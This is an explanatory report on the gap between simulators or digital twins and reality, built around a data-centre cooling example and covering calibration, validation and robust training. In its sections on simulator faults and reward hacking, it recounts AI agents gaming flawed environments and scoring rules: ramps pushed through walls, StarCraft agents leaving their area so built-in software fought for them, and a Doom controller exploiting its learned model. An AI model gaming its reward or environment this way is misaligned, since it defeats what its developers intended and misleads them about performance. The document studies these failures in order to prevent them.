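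The lemma compares one policy's scores in two environments, but the owner wants to know how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one available. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the lemma's bound. In the worst case, the twin's score is too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by the full bound.

### Faults that optimisers have found

The calculation with 100 settings treated the errors as random and independent. Errors in a real simulator are often systematic, so the same action in the same situation gives the same wrong result every time. An optimiser that finds such an error can base its whole policy on it.

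Roboticists met this problem early. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, and used an evolutionary search to find neural networks that could steer it around obstacles. In a simulation without random noise, one network circled the arena endlessly by turning exactly 90 degrees each time, and scored well even though it was blind on one side. The real robot never turns through exactly the same angle twice, so it strayed from this route and hit things.

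Too much noise caused a different failure. Jakobi and colleagues also evolved networks that drove towards a lamp, some of them in a simulation with twice the real noise. One of these networks needed the extra noise to push both light-sensor readings high enough at once to drive the robot forward. Under its control, the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp into the wall.

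Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, found the same kind of problem in a learned model. They used a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores a point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained neural networks to predict what would happen next, and then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned version of the game. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which no movement does in the real game. The controller had more ways to influence the model's predictions because it could read the model's internal memory, whereas a human player sees only the screen.

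They then varied how random the model's predictions were. At the least random setting, the controller scored 2,086 in the learned game and 193 in the real one, slightly below the 210 for random play. The monsters in that version never fired, whatever the player did, so nearly every policy, however simple, earned a near-perfect score and the controller had nothing to learn from. At a more random setting, the controller scored 918 in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one. That version still predicted the score inaccurately, but it had enough fireballs for the controller to learn to dodge them.

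Hand-written simulators have such faults too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. In one, developers trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground.

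### Model exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper by researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Stanford, turns this pattern into a definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

*M*(π) > *M*(π′) and *R*(π′) > *R*(π)

A twin is exploitable when it ranks π above π′ but the real environment ranks π′ above π. Only the order matters, so a twin that overstates every saving equally is not exploitable. A twin whose errors never exceed a tenth of a point may still be exploitable, because small errors can reverse the order of two close options.

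The paper's main theorem is that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The twin and the building will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's least random game did.

Here, a set of policies is "large" if it contains at least one policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Mathematicians say that such a set contains an open subset. The policies available to a flexible neural network form a large set if the network can adjust its action probabilities separately in each situation, but a list of 100 fixed settings does not.

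Reversals are hard to avoid because a twin can get the direction of every effect right and still rank a worse policy higher. In an invented example, the controller chooses randomly between cold and warm water, and the team can adjust the probability of warm water separately for night and noon. Each percentage point added to that probability raises the score in the twin by 2 at night and 1 at noon, and the score in the building by 3 at night and 1 at noon. If the team lowers the probability by 2 points at night and raises it by 5 at noon, the score changes by −4 + 5 = +1 in the twin but by −6 + 5 = −1 in the building.

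Any mismatch in these proportions allows some combination of this kind. The proof shows that if the proportions match throughout even a small region of policies, the twin and the building must rank all policies the same way. This is because a policy's score is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a ratio in a small region determine its values everywhere.

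Reversals can occur even among policies that a sensible optimiser might return. The theorem holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best score, however small the margin. It also holds for policies that choose one action almost every time.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a controller that can observe the whole situation, and the same scoring rule in the model and in reality. It doesn't strictly apply to a real data centre, which has continuous temperatures and hidden faults, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves those cases to later work. However, hidden faults probably wouldn't make the twin's rankings more reliable.

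The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the difference will matter. The twin's best policy may still be the building's best policy. If the team is choosing from a short list, the twin may well rank every policy on it correctly. For example, if each predicted score is within half a point of the real one, the twin will correctly order any two policies whose real scores differ by more than one point.

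### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals may be harmless, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable only if the two policies' scores differ by more than ε in the model and by more than ε the other way in reality. The paper then uses Lobel and Parr's bound to find the longest effective horizon at which such a reversal is impossible:

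*H*(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. In the cooling example, a tolerance of 1 equals the largest possible saving over one quarter of an hour. If the twin's total variation error is 0.01, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/0.1 = 11 steps, or 2 hours and 45 minutes. Cutting the error tenfold, to 0.001, lengthens the horizon only to about 33 steps, or just over eight hours. A full day would require an error of about 0.0001, which is probably unattainable for any model of a building full of people and ageing equipment.

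The team can instead shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor. With an effective horizon under three hours, though, the controller would have little reason to cool the hall at 6 a.m. to prepare for a hot afternoon. The trade can still be worthwhile. The paper cites 2015 work by Nan Jiang and colleagues, which found that a planner should look less far ahead when its model is based on little data.

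The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee. From step 12, the formula no longer rules out a reversal larger than the tolerance, but that doesn't mean one will occur. A controller trained over a whole day in the same twin might still work well, especially if the hall recovers quickly from disturbances.

Even inside the safe horizon, the guarantee covers only cases where the twin ranks the wrong policy clearly higher. Suppose the twin predicts that two policies each have a 1% chance per step of a fault that ends all savings for good. In the building, the chance is zero for policy A and 2% for policy B. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, both policies score 10 in the twin, while in the building A scores 11 and B about 9.2. The twin's errors are within the 0.01 limit, and the pair does not count as a reversal because the twin scores both policies equally. But a tiny extra difference could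 lead the optimiser to pick B, which scores 1.8 points less than A in the building. Lobel and Parr's argument about the chosen policy implies that the owner should allow for a loss of up to twice the tolerance.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking differs from the failures described so far because the fault is in the scoring rule rather than the twin. Suppose the cooling team's score counts only the electricity used by the chillers. The controller could then warm the water until the servers' own fans speed up and use more power than the chillers save. Even if the twin predicted all of this accurately, training would still produce a policy the owner doesn't want.

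Dharna and colleagues separate their cases in much the same way, though the classification can depend on how the developers fix the problem. In one case, developers were training AI agents to fight small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The rewards rose, but the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, where the game's own, fairly competent software took over and fought for them. The developers changed the boundary so that the software no longer stepped in, so Dharna and colleagues count this as a flaw in the environment. If the developers had penalised the agents for leaving the area instead, it would have counted as reward hacking.

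Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking, but the converse does not hold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a model reverses the ranking of two policies, there is a faulty scoring rule that reverses the same ranking in the real environment.

The converse does not hold, because some differences between scoring rules cannot be reproduced by any error in a twin. For example, one rule might give a point whenever the controller chooses cold water, and another whenever it chooses warm water, regardless of what happens to the hall. These rules rank "always cold" and "always warm" in opposite orders. But under either rule, a policy's score depends only on its own actions, so it is the same in every twin, however inaccurate, and no error in a twin can reverse the ranking. For the same reason, improving the twin cannot repair a bad scoring rule.

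The theory of reward hacking is also more encouraging about finite lists of policies. Joar Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that almost any finite list has an imperfect scoring rule that never reverses the order of two policies. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the equivalent guarantee for models. The counterexample is fairly harmless because every possible model ranks its three policies in the same order. No model can be imperfect but safe in that case, since none gets the order wrong. Nobody yet knows which finite lists do allow an imperfect but safe model.

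Both problems are instances of Goodhart's law, usually stated as a warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The twin's score measures how well a policy will work, and training makes that score the target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where people also change their behaviour in response to the target. The pumps and chillers in a data centre don't do that, but the twin's score can still become misleading.

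Moving the optimiser into the real world does not entirely solve this. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search on real hardware to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The winning circuit earned a near-perfect score without oscillating stably. It worked as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. It scored well partly because the signal was checked for only two milliseconds at a time. But the circuit also depended on those computers, so a test in that laboratory could not show how it would behave in a room without them.

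## Finding and correcting the differences between the twin and the real environment

When a policy does worse in the building than in the twin, adjusting the twin's parameters until the two agree can hide the fault. Suppose the cooling team has added the recirculated exhaust air that its first twin left out, but a newly trained policy still lets one inlet get a degree hotter in the building than in the twin. The twin's airflow may be wrong, a thermometer may be in the wrong place, or a valve may open five minutes later than it does in the twin. If the valve is the cause and the team changes the airflow instead, the temperatures will match for that afternoon, but the twin will then have the wrong airflow as well as the wrong valve timing.

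### Where the gap comes from

*Physical AI* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, groups the causes of the sim-to-real gap into dynamics, observation, distribution and objective. It places slow or weak equipment under dynamics and late sensor readings under observation. The table below puts action and delay in a separate row because engineers can often measure and correct a delay without changing the rest of the model. The tests and remedies otherwise follow the survey, adapted to the data centre.

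| Source of the gap | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics: how the environment responds | Temperatures overshoot or settle at the wrong level | Give the twin and the building the same commands and compare the responses | Fit the parameters, or add the missing mechanism |
| Sensing: what the system observes | The policy makes sensible decisions for a situation that isn't the real one | Compare real and simulated readings when the true temperatures are the same | Recalibrate the sensors, or model their noise and bias |
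| Action and delay: how and when commands take effect | The right command arrives too late, and temperatures swing back and forth | Log when the controller sends each command and when the equipment carries it out | Model the delay and the equipment's limits |
| Objective: what counts as success | Runs pass in the twin and fail in the building | Check a sample of passes against what physically happened | Rewrite the score, and rescore the old runs |
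| Range of situations: what training covered | Failures cluster in particular weather or at particular loads | Break the results down by condition | Collect data and train in the missing conditions |

To tell these causes apart, the survey calls for logs of what the system commanded, what the equipment did and what happened next. A pass or fail mark alone doesn't show whether the system made a bad decision or the equipment carried out a good one badly.

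One example involves robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the robots keep stalling as they pull, so engineers rebuild the scene in simulation from the logs and a scan. The simulated robot approaches and grips the handle just as the real one did, but then opens the drawer without difficulty, so the error is most likely in the simulated drawer. The engineers pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. They add both to the simulation, fit them to the measured forces, retrain the policy, and test it on other drawers at that site and elsewhere.

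A system may need separate corrections for different errors. *Video2Sim2Real* (Oiu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds a digital twin of a tabletop from a single video of a person handling objects, then uses the twin to work out how a robot hand could do the same task. Slight errors in the reconstructed shapes and positions can make the movement fail when the real robot simply repeats it. One neural network therefore corrects the hand's position using a fresh 3D view of the object, and another adjusts the fingers for errors in the physics of contact.

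### Replaying recorded inputs

The easiest check, which doesn't require building anything, is to repeat some of the policy's successful runs in the twin with a smaller time step or tighter numerical tolerances, and discard any behaviour that stops working. *Physical AI* recommends doing this before using a simulator to produce a large dataset, because otherwise the same numerical fault can end up in thousands of training examples.

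Next the team replays a real day by feeding the recorded weather, server load and water temperatures into the twin and comparing the predicted inlet temperatures with the thermometer readings. The policy makes no decisions during a replay, so any mismatch must come from the dynamics, the sensors, the delays or a mistake in the records.

The team should run the replay in two ways. In a one-step test, it resets the twin to the measured temperatures every 15 minutes and checks only the next prediction. In a long-run test, it sets the temperatures once, at midnight, and lets the twin continue from its own predictions for the rest of the day.

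Suppose the twin reads 0.05 °C too low at every step, and 90% of any error carries over to the next step because the hall returns to balance slowly. In the long-run test, the error climbs towards:

0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 °C

That equals the entire tolerance for reading too low. If the one-step errors were instead random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, they would partly cancel. The long-run error would then have a standard deviation of only about 0.11 °C. So even a tiny one-step error deserves attention if it always has the same sign.

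If the one-step errors are small but the long-run error is large, the twin often lacks a slow process, such as the storage of heat in a concrete floor. Large one-step errors suggest a faulty sensor, a delay or a wrong immediate response to a command. If the twin does well on both tests and the policy still fails in the building, the policy is probably doing something that the recorded day didn't include.

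Long replays don't suit every system. A drone that repeats recorded commands soon drifts or tips over, however good the simulator is, because nothing corrects its small errors. Engineers have to compare short stretches of flight instead.

### Swapping in real parts

If the replay leaves several possible causes, the team can replace parts of the twin with real ones, one at a time. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing. The team might connect the simulated hall to the computer that will run the controller, then to the real valve, then to the real thermometers, and repeat the same run each time. If the temperatures start to swing only after the real valve is connected, the twin's model of the valve is probably wrong.

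Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, used this method with a quadrotor, a four-propeller drone. They trained policies in simulation to fly it through narrow openings using images from its camera and measurements of its tilt. The drone is 38 cm wide and 10 cm high, and the openings are 60 cm by 20 cm. When an opening is tilted, the drone must tilt to match, with only 5 cm to spare above and below its body.

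With a single opening, the policies transferred well. The real drone flew through it in 29 of 30 attempts when the opening was rolled by up to 60°, and in 27 of 30 when it was rolled further. Wu and colleagues then placed two or three openings close together. The drone flew these tracks too, but some policies that completed a track in simulation hit the edge of the second or third opening in reality. The policies on the real drone used images, and had learned by imitating policies that received exact information about the drone's speed and the next opening. On one track with three openings staggered from side to side, policies with this exact information completed 94.5% of simulated flights.

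Wu and colleagues think part of the cause is that small errors at the first opening grow by the time the drone reaches the next. But the real and simulated flights were still very similar after the first opening, and they suggest two further causes. The policy has to infer things such as its speed from a memory of earlier images, and that memory may differ from the one it would have formed in simulation, even when the drone is in the same place. The openings are also so close together that the drone has little room to correct a mistake. Both are hypotheses, and a replay that compared only positions would have missed any difference in memory.

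These failures occurred on a hardware-in-the-loop rig. A real drone flew in an empty space while a motion-capture system tracked it, and a computer drew what the camera would have seen if the openings had been there. The motors, air and delays were real. Because the computer drew the images, the real camera can't have caused these failures, though errors in the tracking system might have.

Wu and colleagues had already measured what they could. To find how much thrust each throttle setting gives, they hung extra weights on the drone and recorded the throttle and battery voltage while it hovered, from a full battery to an empty one. They also measured how long the camera and the neural network take, and fitted the delay between a command and the drone's response, which averages about 20 milliseconds for rotation.

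The gap also depended on the policy. When Wu and colleagues trained the image-based policies without random pushes, success on the rig fell sharply for openings tilted by 60° or 80°. Leaving out the pushes made little difference to policies that received exact speeds and positions. So a simulator that is good enough for one policy can be inadequate for another on the same drone, which is a reason to repeat these tests after a major change to the policy.

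Swapping parts one at a time can miss a fault that arises only when parts act together, such as a thermometer that reports late and a slow valve. The team should therefore finish by testing with all the real parts in place.

### Paired trials and the meaning of success

A paired trial runs the same policy under matched conditions in the twin and in the building. The team can't control the weather, so it runs the policy in the building first, records the weather, the server load and the starting temperatures, and then gives the twin the same conditions. Unlike a replay, a paired trial lets the policy choose its own commands in both, so a small difference at 9 a.m. may lead to a different decision at 9:15 and a large difference by noon.

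One pair proves little, because a technician may have propped a door open that day. If five pairs show the building 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.4 degrees warmer than the twin, the twin has a consistent error that the team can look for. If the differences range from −0.5 to 2.9, something that varies from day to day is missing from the twin or from the records. (Whether the twin ranks several policies correctly is a separate question, and needs trials of more than one policy.)

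Finally, the team should check that a run scored as a success in the twin would also be a success in the building. Suppose the twin's score uses 15-minute averages. An inlet that spends four minutes at 29 °C and eleven minutes at 26 °C averages 26.8 °C, so the run passes, although the air was two degrees over the 27 °C limit for four minutes.

A policy's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a policy to keep the centre of their drone within 5 cm of the centre of each opening, with no requirement on the drone's tilt. In simulation, it completed 98.4% of flights on one three-opening track by that measure, but none when they counted only flights in which the whole drone fitted through the openings.

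### Calibration and discrepancy

Once the team knows that the dynamics are at fault, it can calibrate the twin by adjusting the parameters until the output matches measurements. Engineers often do this informally and then use the fitted model as though its parameters were now correct. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) proposed a more careful method, which they tried on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. Their predictions allow for the remaining uncertainty in the fitted parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan also try to correct the model discrepancy, which is the error that remains even with the best-fitting parameters.

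*Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, an engineering volume that applies the method, gives the underlying relation as:

*y*<sub>obs</sub>(*x*) = *y*<sub>sim</sub>(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*) + ε

Here *x* stands for the conditions, such as the server load and the water temperature. The measurement *y*<sub>obs</sub> equals the model's output *y*<sub>sim</sub> with parameters θ, plus the discrepancy δ, plus measurement noise ε. Averaging many readings reduces the noise, which changes from one reading to the next, but not the discrepancy, which is the same whenever the conditions are the same.

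A team can use the relation to correct its twin. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* describes a digital twin whose engineers estimate δ from data and add it to the output of a physics model. When δ comes from a machine-learning program, the result is a "grey box", part physics ("white box") and part learned ("black box").

Some corrections change the model's inputs instead. *Physical AI* describes ASAP, a system in which developers ran a policy on a humanoid robot and recorded its movements. They then trained a neural network to alter each action in the simulator so that the simulated robot moved like the real one, and trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. The resulting policy followed agile movements more accurately than policies trained in a simulator corrected only by fitting its parameters.

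### How parameters absorb missing structure

A good fit does not show that the fitted parameters are right. In the data centre, suppose the air reaching a rack of servers is warmer than the air leaving the cooling units for two reasons. Recirculated exhaust adds 0.5 °C for each kilowatt the rack uses, and warm pipes under the floor add 2 °C whatever the load:

true rise = 0.5 × load + 2

The twin includes the exhaust but leaves out the pipes, so it models the temperature rise as proportional to the load. The team has measurements at 8, 9 and 10 kilowatts, where the true rises are 6, 6.5 and 7 °C. A least-squares fit to these gives 0.72 °C per kilowatt. The table compares the fitted twin with the building at those loads and at two others.

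| Rack load (kW) | True rise (°C) | Twin's prediction (°C) | Twin's error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 14.4 | +2.4 |

The errors stay below 0.25 °C, well within the tolerance, wherever the team has data, but they are much larger elsewhere. At 2 kilowatts the twin reads about 1.6 °C too cool, so a controller that warms the water until the twin shows 26.2 °C will take the real inlet to 27.8 °C. At 20 kilowatts the twin reads about 2.4 °C too warm, so the controller uses extra electricity to make the water colder than it needs to be.

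The multiple is too high because it includes the effect of heat from the pipes. More data at the same loads would make this wrong estimate look more certain. With a thousand readings at each load and random thermometer noise of 0.3 °C, an analysis that ignores discrepancy would give a multiple of 0.720 with a standard error of about 0.001. The true effect of a kilowatt is 0.5 °C, hundreds of standard errors away.

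Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014) that leaving out the discrepancy can produce biased parameter estimates and unjustified confidence in them. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of lecture slides, presents their example, a "simple machine" whose output is modelled as a multiple of its input, much as in the cooling twin.

Adding a discrepancy term helps, but it raises a difficulty of its own. In the cooling example, all these combinations reproduce the measurements exactly:

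| Multiple | Discrepancy at 8 kW (°C) | At 9 kW (°C) | At 10 kW (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.70 | −1.00 |

The data can't show which of them is right, so the choice depends on what the analyst assumed about the discrepancy beforehand. Analysts often model the discrepancy as a Gaussian process with a mean of zero, which treats it as an unknown smooth curve that is as likely to be positive as negative. In this example, assuming the curve is probably close to zero would favour a multiple near 0.72. An engineer who knew about the pipes could assume a constant positive discrepancy and recover 0.5.

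Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan reached the same conclusion for their machine. With a discrepancy term, their predictions were correct within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameters only when they included realistic assumptions about the discrepancy in the analysis. A correction learned at 8 to 10 kilowatts is therefore useful for racks at 9 kilowatts but poor evidence about racks at 20. If the correction is modelled as a zero-mean Gaussian process, it fades far from the data, so the prediction at 20 kilowatts is mostly the uncorrected twin's.

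Measurements over a wider range would expose the fault. If the team fits the multiple at 2, 8 and 20 kilowatts, the best value is 0.63, which leaves the twin 1.7 °C too cool at 2 kilowatts, 1.0 °C too cool at 8 and 0.6 °C too warm at 20. No multiple removes that pattern, so the team knows the twin lacks a mechanism. Adding a constant lets the twin match all three measurements.

For the same reason, *Physical AI* advises engineers to design calibration experiments around the mechanisms that matter for the task. Engineers can learn little about how fast a robot's motors can respond from slow movements, or about sliding friction from a grip that never slips. Quick reversals and controlled pushes are more informative, as long as they are safe.

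Faults are harder to trace in learned models than in hand-written simulators. An error in a hand-written simulator usually comes from a parameter, a missing mechanism or a numerical setting, whereas errors in a neural network are spread over all its weights. The survey also warns that a world model trained on successful demonstrations has few examples of failure to learn from, and so tends to predict that actions will succeed. Many digital twins are both learned from data and assembled from several coupled parts. The National Academies consider the methods for judging accuracy mature for some physics equations that describe a single component, but less mature for models with either of these features.

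### Validation by intervention

The team can't check the twin's fit with the same measurements it used to fit the twin. *Physical AI* applies the same rule to policies, which a team can't certify with the trials it used to choose them. Real trials are scarce, so the team has to decide early which ones to keep for validation.

Testing the twin on held-back logs is not enough if it will guide decisions. Suppose the owner wants the controller to set the fan speed as well as the water temperature. For years, operators ran the fans at 60% and turned them up to 90% whenever the hall got hot. In the logs, inlets average 23 °C with the fans at 60% and 25 °C at 90%. A twin trained on these logs could predict that speeding up the fans warms the air. It would still predict a held-back year very well, because the operators ran the fans the same way that year.

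The team can expose the mistake by turning the fans up to 90% on an ordinary afternoon and changing nothing else. The twin predicts that the inlets will warm from 23 to 25 °C, but they cool to 22 °C. The team could not see this in the old logs because the fan speed had only ever changed in response to heat.

A held-out intervention is a deliberate change whose results the team doesn't use to fit the twin. The best ones resemble what the new policy will do. The cooling team might use trials with the water at 14 and 16 °C to calibrate the twin and keep those at 18 °C for validation. Before running the 18 °C trials, the team writes down the twin's prediction, for example that the hottest inlet will settle at 25.4 °C with the servers at 70% load. If the team allows the prediction to be at most 0.5 °C too low, the twin fails if the inlet settles at 26.1 °C.

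In *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (*Nature Physics*, 2026), De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues worry that "digital twin" is losing its scientific meaning as its use spreads. They want to reserve the term for computational models that people can update, test against interventions and show to be wrong. A detailed replica that makes no testable claim would not count.

Regular updates can hide a twin's failure to meet that standard. If software refits the cooling twin to the thermometers every hour, the twin will nearly always match the latest readings, even if it is useless for predicting what warmer water will do. The team should freeze a copy of the twin before each intervention and compare that copy's predictions with the results. If the copy fails, the team can use the results to repair the twin, but it then needs a new intervention to validate the repair.

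### Tuning the twin for the policy it trains

Calibration makes a twin predict better, and better predictions don't always produce better policies, as Lambert and colleagues found with their cart and half-cheetah. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, propose choosing the simulator's parameters by the real performance of the policy that the simulator produces. If *M*<sub>θ</sub>(π) is a policy's score in a simulator with parameters θ, the problem has two levels:

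choose θ to maximise *R*(π<sub>θ</sub>), where π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy that maximises *M*<sub>θ</sub>(π)

The inner level is ordinary training in the simulator. At the outer level, developers run the trained policy in the real environment and adjust θ to raise its real score. They repeat this until the real score stops improving.

To adjust θ, they need to know how a small change in the simulator would change the trained policy. Retraining once for every parameter would be slow. Anand and colleagues instead use the fact that at the end of training, no small change to the policy improves its simulated score. If φ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and *g* for the slope of the score as φ changes, then *g*(φ, θ) = 0. A small change in θ disturbs this balance, and φ has to move to restore it:

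dφ/dθ = −(∂*g*/∂φ)<sup>−1</sup> ∂*g*/∂θ

Combining this with data from the real runs gives the direction in which to move θ. Anand and colleagues also show that each adjustment can be made before training finishes, as long as the policy changes much faster than the simulator.

One test of the method used a small simulated drone that had to hover at a chosen point. The drone's true mass was 33 grams, but the simulator started with half that, and the policy trained in it hovered in the wrong place. After tuning, the policy performed almost as well as possible, even though the simulator's value for the mass was still wrong. The task didn't require the correct mass, so the method could succeed without finding it.

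The "real world" in this test was a second copy of the same simulator with the correct mass, so the experiment shows that the calculation works but provides little evidence about real drones. Training the policy further in that second copy also reduced the gap. Anand and colleagues argue that tuning the simulator can still be preferable, because it may have only a few meaningful parameters while a policy network has very many.

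A less accurate twin can train a better controller. Suppose the cooling twin predicts the average inlet temperature perfectly but leaves out gusts of exhaust air, which make the real temperature swing by up to a degree either way. A controller trained in it warms the water until the average reaches the 27 °C limit, so the real inlet temperature is over the limit about half the time. If the team makes the twin read one degree too warm, the controller stops at a real average of 26 °C, and the inlet temperature stays within the limit despite the gusts.

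If the owner later fits panels that stop the gusts, the twin's deliberate one-degree error will remain and waste about $40,000 a year on unnecessary cooling. It also makes the twin's temperature predictions a degree out for every other use. To limit these problems, Anand and colleagues use predictive accuracy as a tie-breaker. When several settings of θ lead to equally good policies, developers can choose the one that predicts best. If even that setting predicts poorly, the team should judge the resulting policies in the twin that meets its tolerances.

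The method finds the best parameters near its starting point, which may not be the best overall, and it won't work if no parameter setting would train a good policy. It also requires running each intermediate policy in the real environment, including the early ones trained in a badly tuned twin. The data centre's owner would have to let those policies control live cooling equipment, at least within limits that the older safety system enforces.

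## Training the system to tolerate the remaining error

Calibration leaves some error, and the team may not know where it is. The cooling twin could still be half a degree out in weather for which nobody has checked it against real measurements. The team can change the controller's training to prepare it for such errors, but this will reduce energy savings or require more computation or time on the real equipment.

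### Domain randomisation

The most common method is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training. The team gives a range to each parameter it is unsure of. In the cooling twin, the valve might take between 2 and 8 minutes to open, and each thermometer might read up to 0.3 °C too high or too low. The software draws new values at the start of every simulated day, and the controller must act without knowing them. Training maximises the average score over all these versions of the hall, so it discards a policy that depends on the valve taking exactly 5 minutes, because that policy does badly on most days.

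*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the method's history. In 2017, developers trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a real Rubik's Cube by widening the ranges of random variation as its policy improved. But in a 2018 project on a four-legged robot, randomising the dynamics was not enough, and the developers also had to improve their model of the motors.

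The benefit of varying simulation parameters during training depends a good deal on which ones are varied. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying camera position and table height improved a robot arm's performance in real trials the most. Varying lighting, backgrounds and clutter helped less, though varying all five together worked best.

*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that domain randomisation assumes the real system resembles one of the versions, which nothing guarantees. The assumption fails for the twin that left out the warm pipes under the floor, which treats the temperature rise as a multiple of the rack's load. The correct multiple is 1.5 °C per kilowatt for a rack using 2 kilowatts and 0.6 for one using 20, so the team would have to vary it over that whole range. At 20 kilowatts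 the controller would then prepare for a rise of 12 to 30 °C, when the true rise is 12, and would keep the water far too cold. The team would do better to keep the fitted multiple of 0.72 and add a random error of up to 2.5 °C either way. This also covers the true rise at both loads, and the range at 20 kilowatts is only about 12 to 17 °C.

Even well-chosen ranges can be too wide. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may act cautiously even when conditions are normal, and that implausible combinations of parameters teach it the wrong behaviour. Giving the policy a memory can reduce this caution. If the inlets respond eight minutes after a command instead of three, the controller can infer that the valve is slow and adjust. He and Xu describe a walking robot that adapts in this way within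 a fraction of a second.

### Nominal, average and worst-case choices

Once a team has several plausible twins, it must decide how to combine their scores. Suppose the nominal twin, which uses the best estimate of every parameter, predicts that setting A will save 14% and setting B 10%. In the worst plausible twin, A saves 2% and B saves 8%. (These figures are invented, like the others for the data centre.)

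| Rule | Setting A | Setting B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal twin only | 14% | 10% | A |
| Average of the two twins | 8% | 9% | B |
| Worst case | 2% | 8% | B |

Running the controller costs 5% of the cooling bill, so in the worst twin, A loses the owner $60,000 a year, while B still makes $60,000. In the nominal twin, A makes $180,000 a year and B makes $100,000.

The result of the average rule depends on how likely each twin is to be right. The table gives them equal weight, but if the nominal twin has more than a 60% chance of being right, the rule selects A. The worst-case rule uses no probabilities, so its result depends heavily on which twins the team includes. If an engineer adds a twin in which water above 12 °C overheats the servers, the rule selects 12 °C, however unlikely that twin is to be right.

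A compromise is to average over only the worst part of the range, a measure known as conditional value at risk. If the nominal twin has an 80% chance of being right, A has the better overall average, at 11.6% against 9.6% for B. Over the worst 25% of outcomes, weighted by probability, A averages 4.4% and B 8.4%, so B is the better choice by this measure. EPOpt, a 2017 method that He and Xu describe, trains policies this way and revises its set of simulators as real data arrive. Another 2017 method trains a second network to push the robot off balance while the robot learns.

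He and Xu conclude that such caution helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise sacrifices performance unnecessarily. The cooling team could reasonably apply different rules to inlet limits and savings, first rejecting any policy that lets the inlets exceed their limit in any plausible twin, then choosing the remaining policy with the best average saving.

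### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

A team that learns its twin from data can train several, for instance five neural networks with different starting values and different samples of the logs. Together they form an ensemble. The five usually agree where the logs hold plenty of data and tend to disagree elsewhere, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. The controller can train in all five, much as in domain randomisation, or the team can subtract a penalty:

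penalised score = predicted score − λ × uncertainty

Dann and colleagues note that such penalties, which researchers call pessimism, are particularly common when a system has to learn entirely from existing records. The number λ sets how cautious the controller is. In the earlier example, a setting near 12 °C appeared to save 14% with a standard error of 1 point, and a setting at 18 °C appeared to save 18% with a standard error of 5. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 13.5 and 15.5, and the controller picks 18 °C. With λ at 2, they are 12 and 8, and it picks 12 °C. The team can't work out the right λ from the twins, so it has to judge from how serious a mistake would be, or from real trials.

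The twins in an ensemble can also share the same error. Five twins that all leave out the warm pipes, fitted to the same racks at 8 to 10 kilowatts, would each predict a rise about 1.6 °C too low at 2 kilowatts. Because their predictions would be nearly the same, the penalty would be close to zero. Building some of the twins on different assumptions helps, for example by including in one of them a source of heat that doesn't depend on load.

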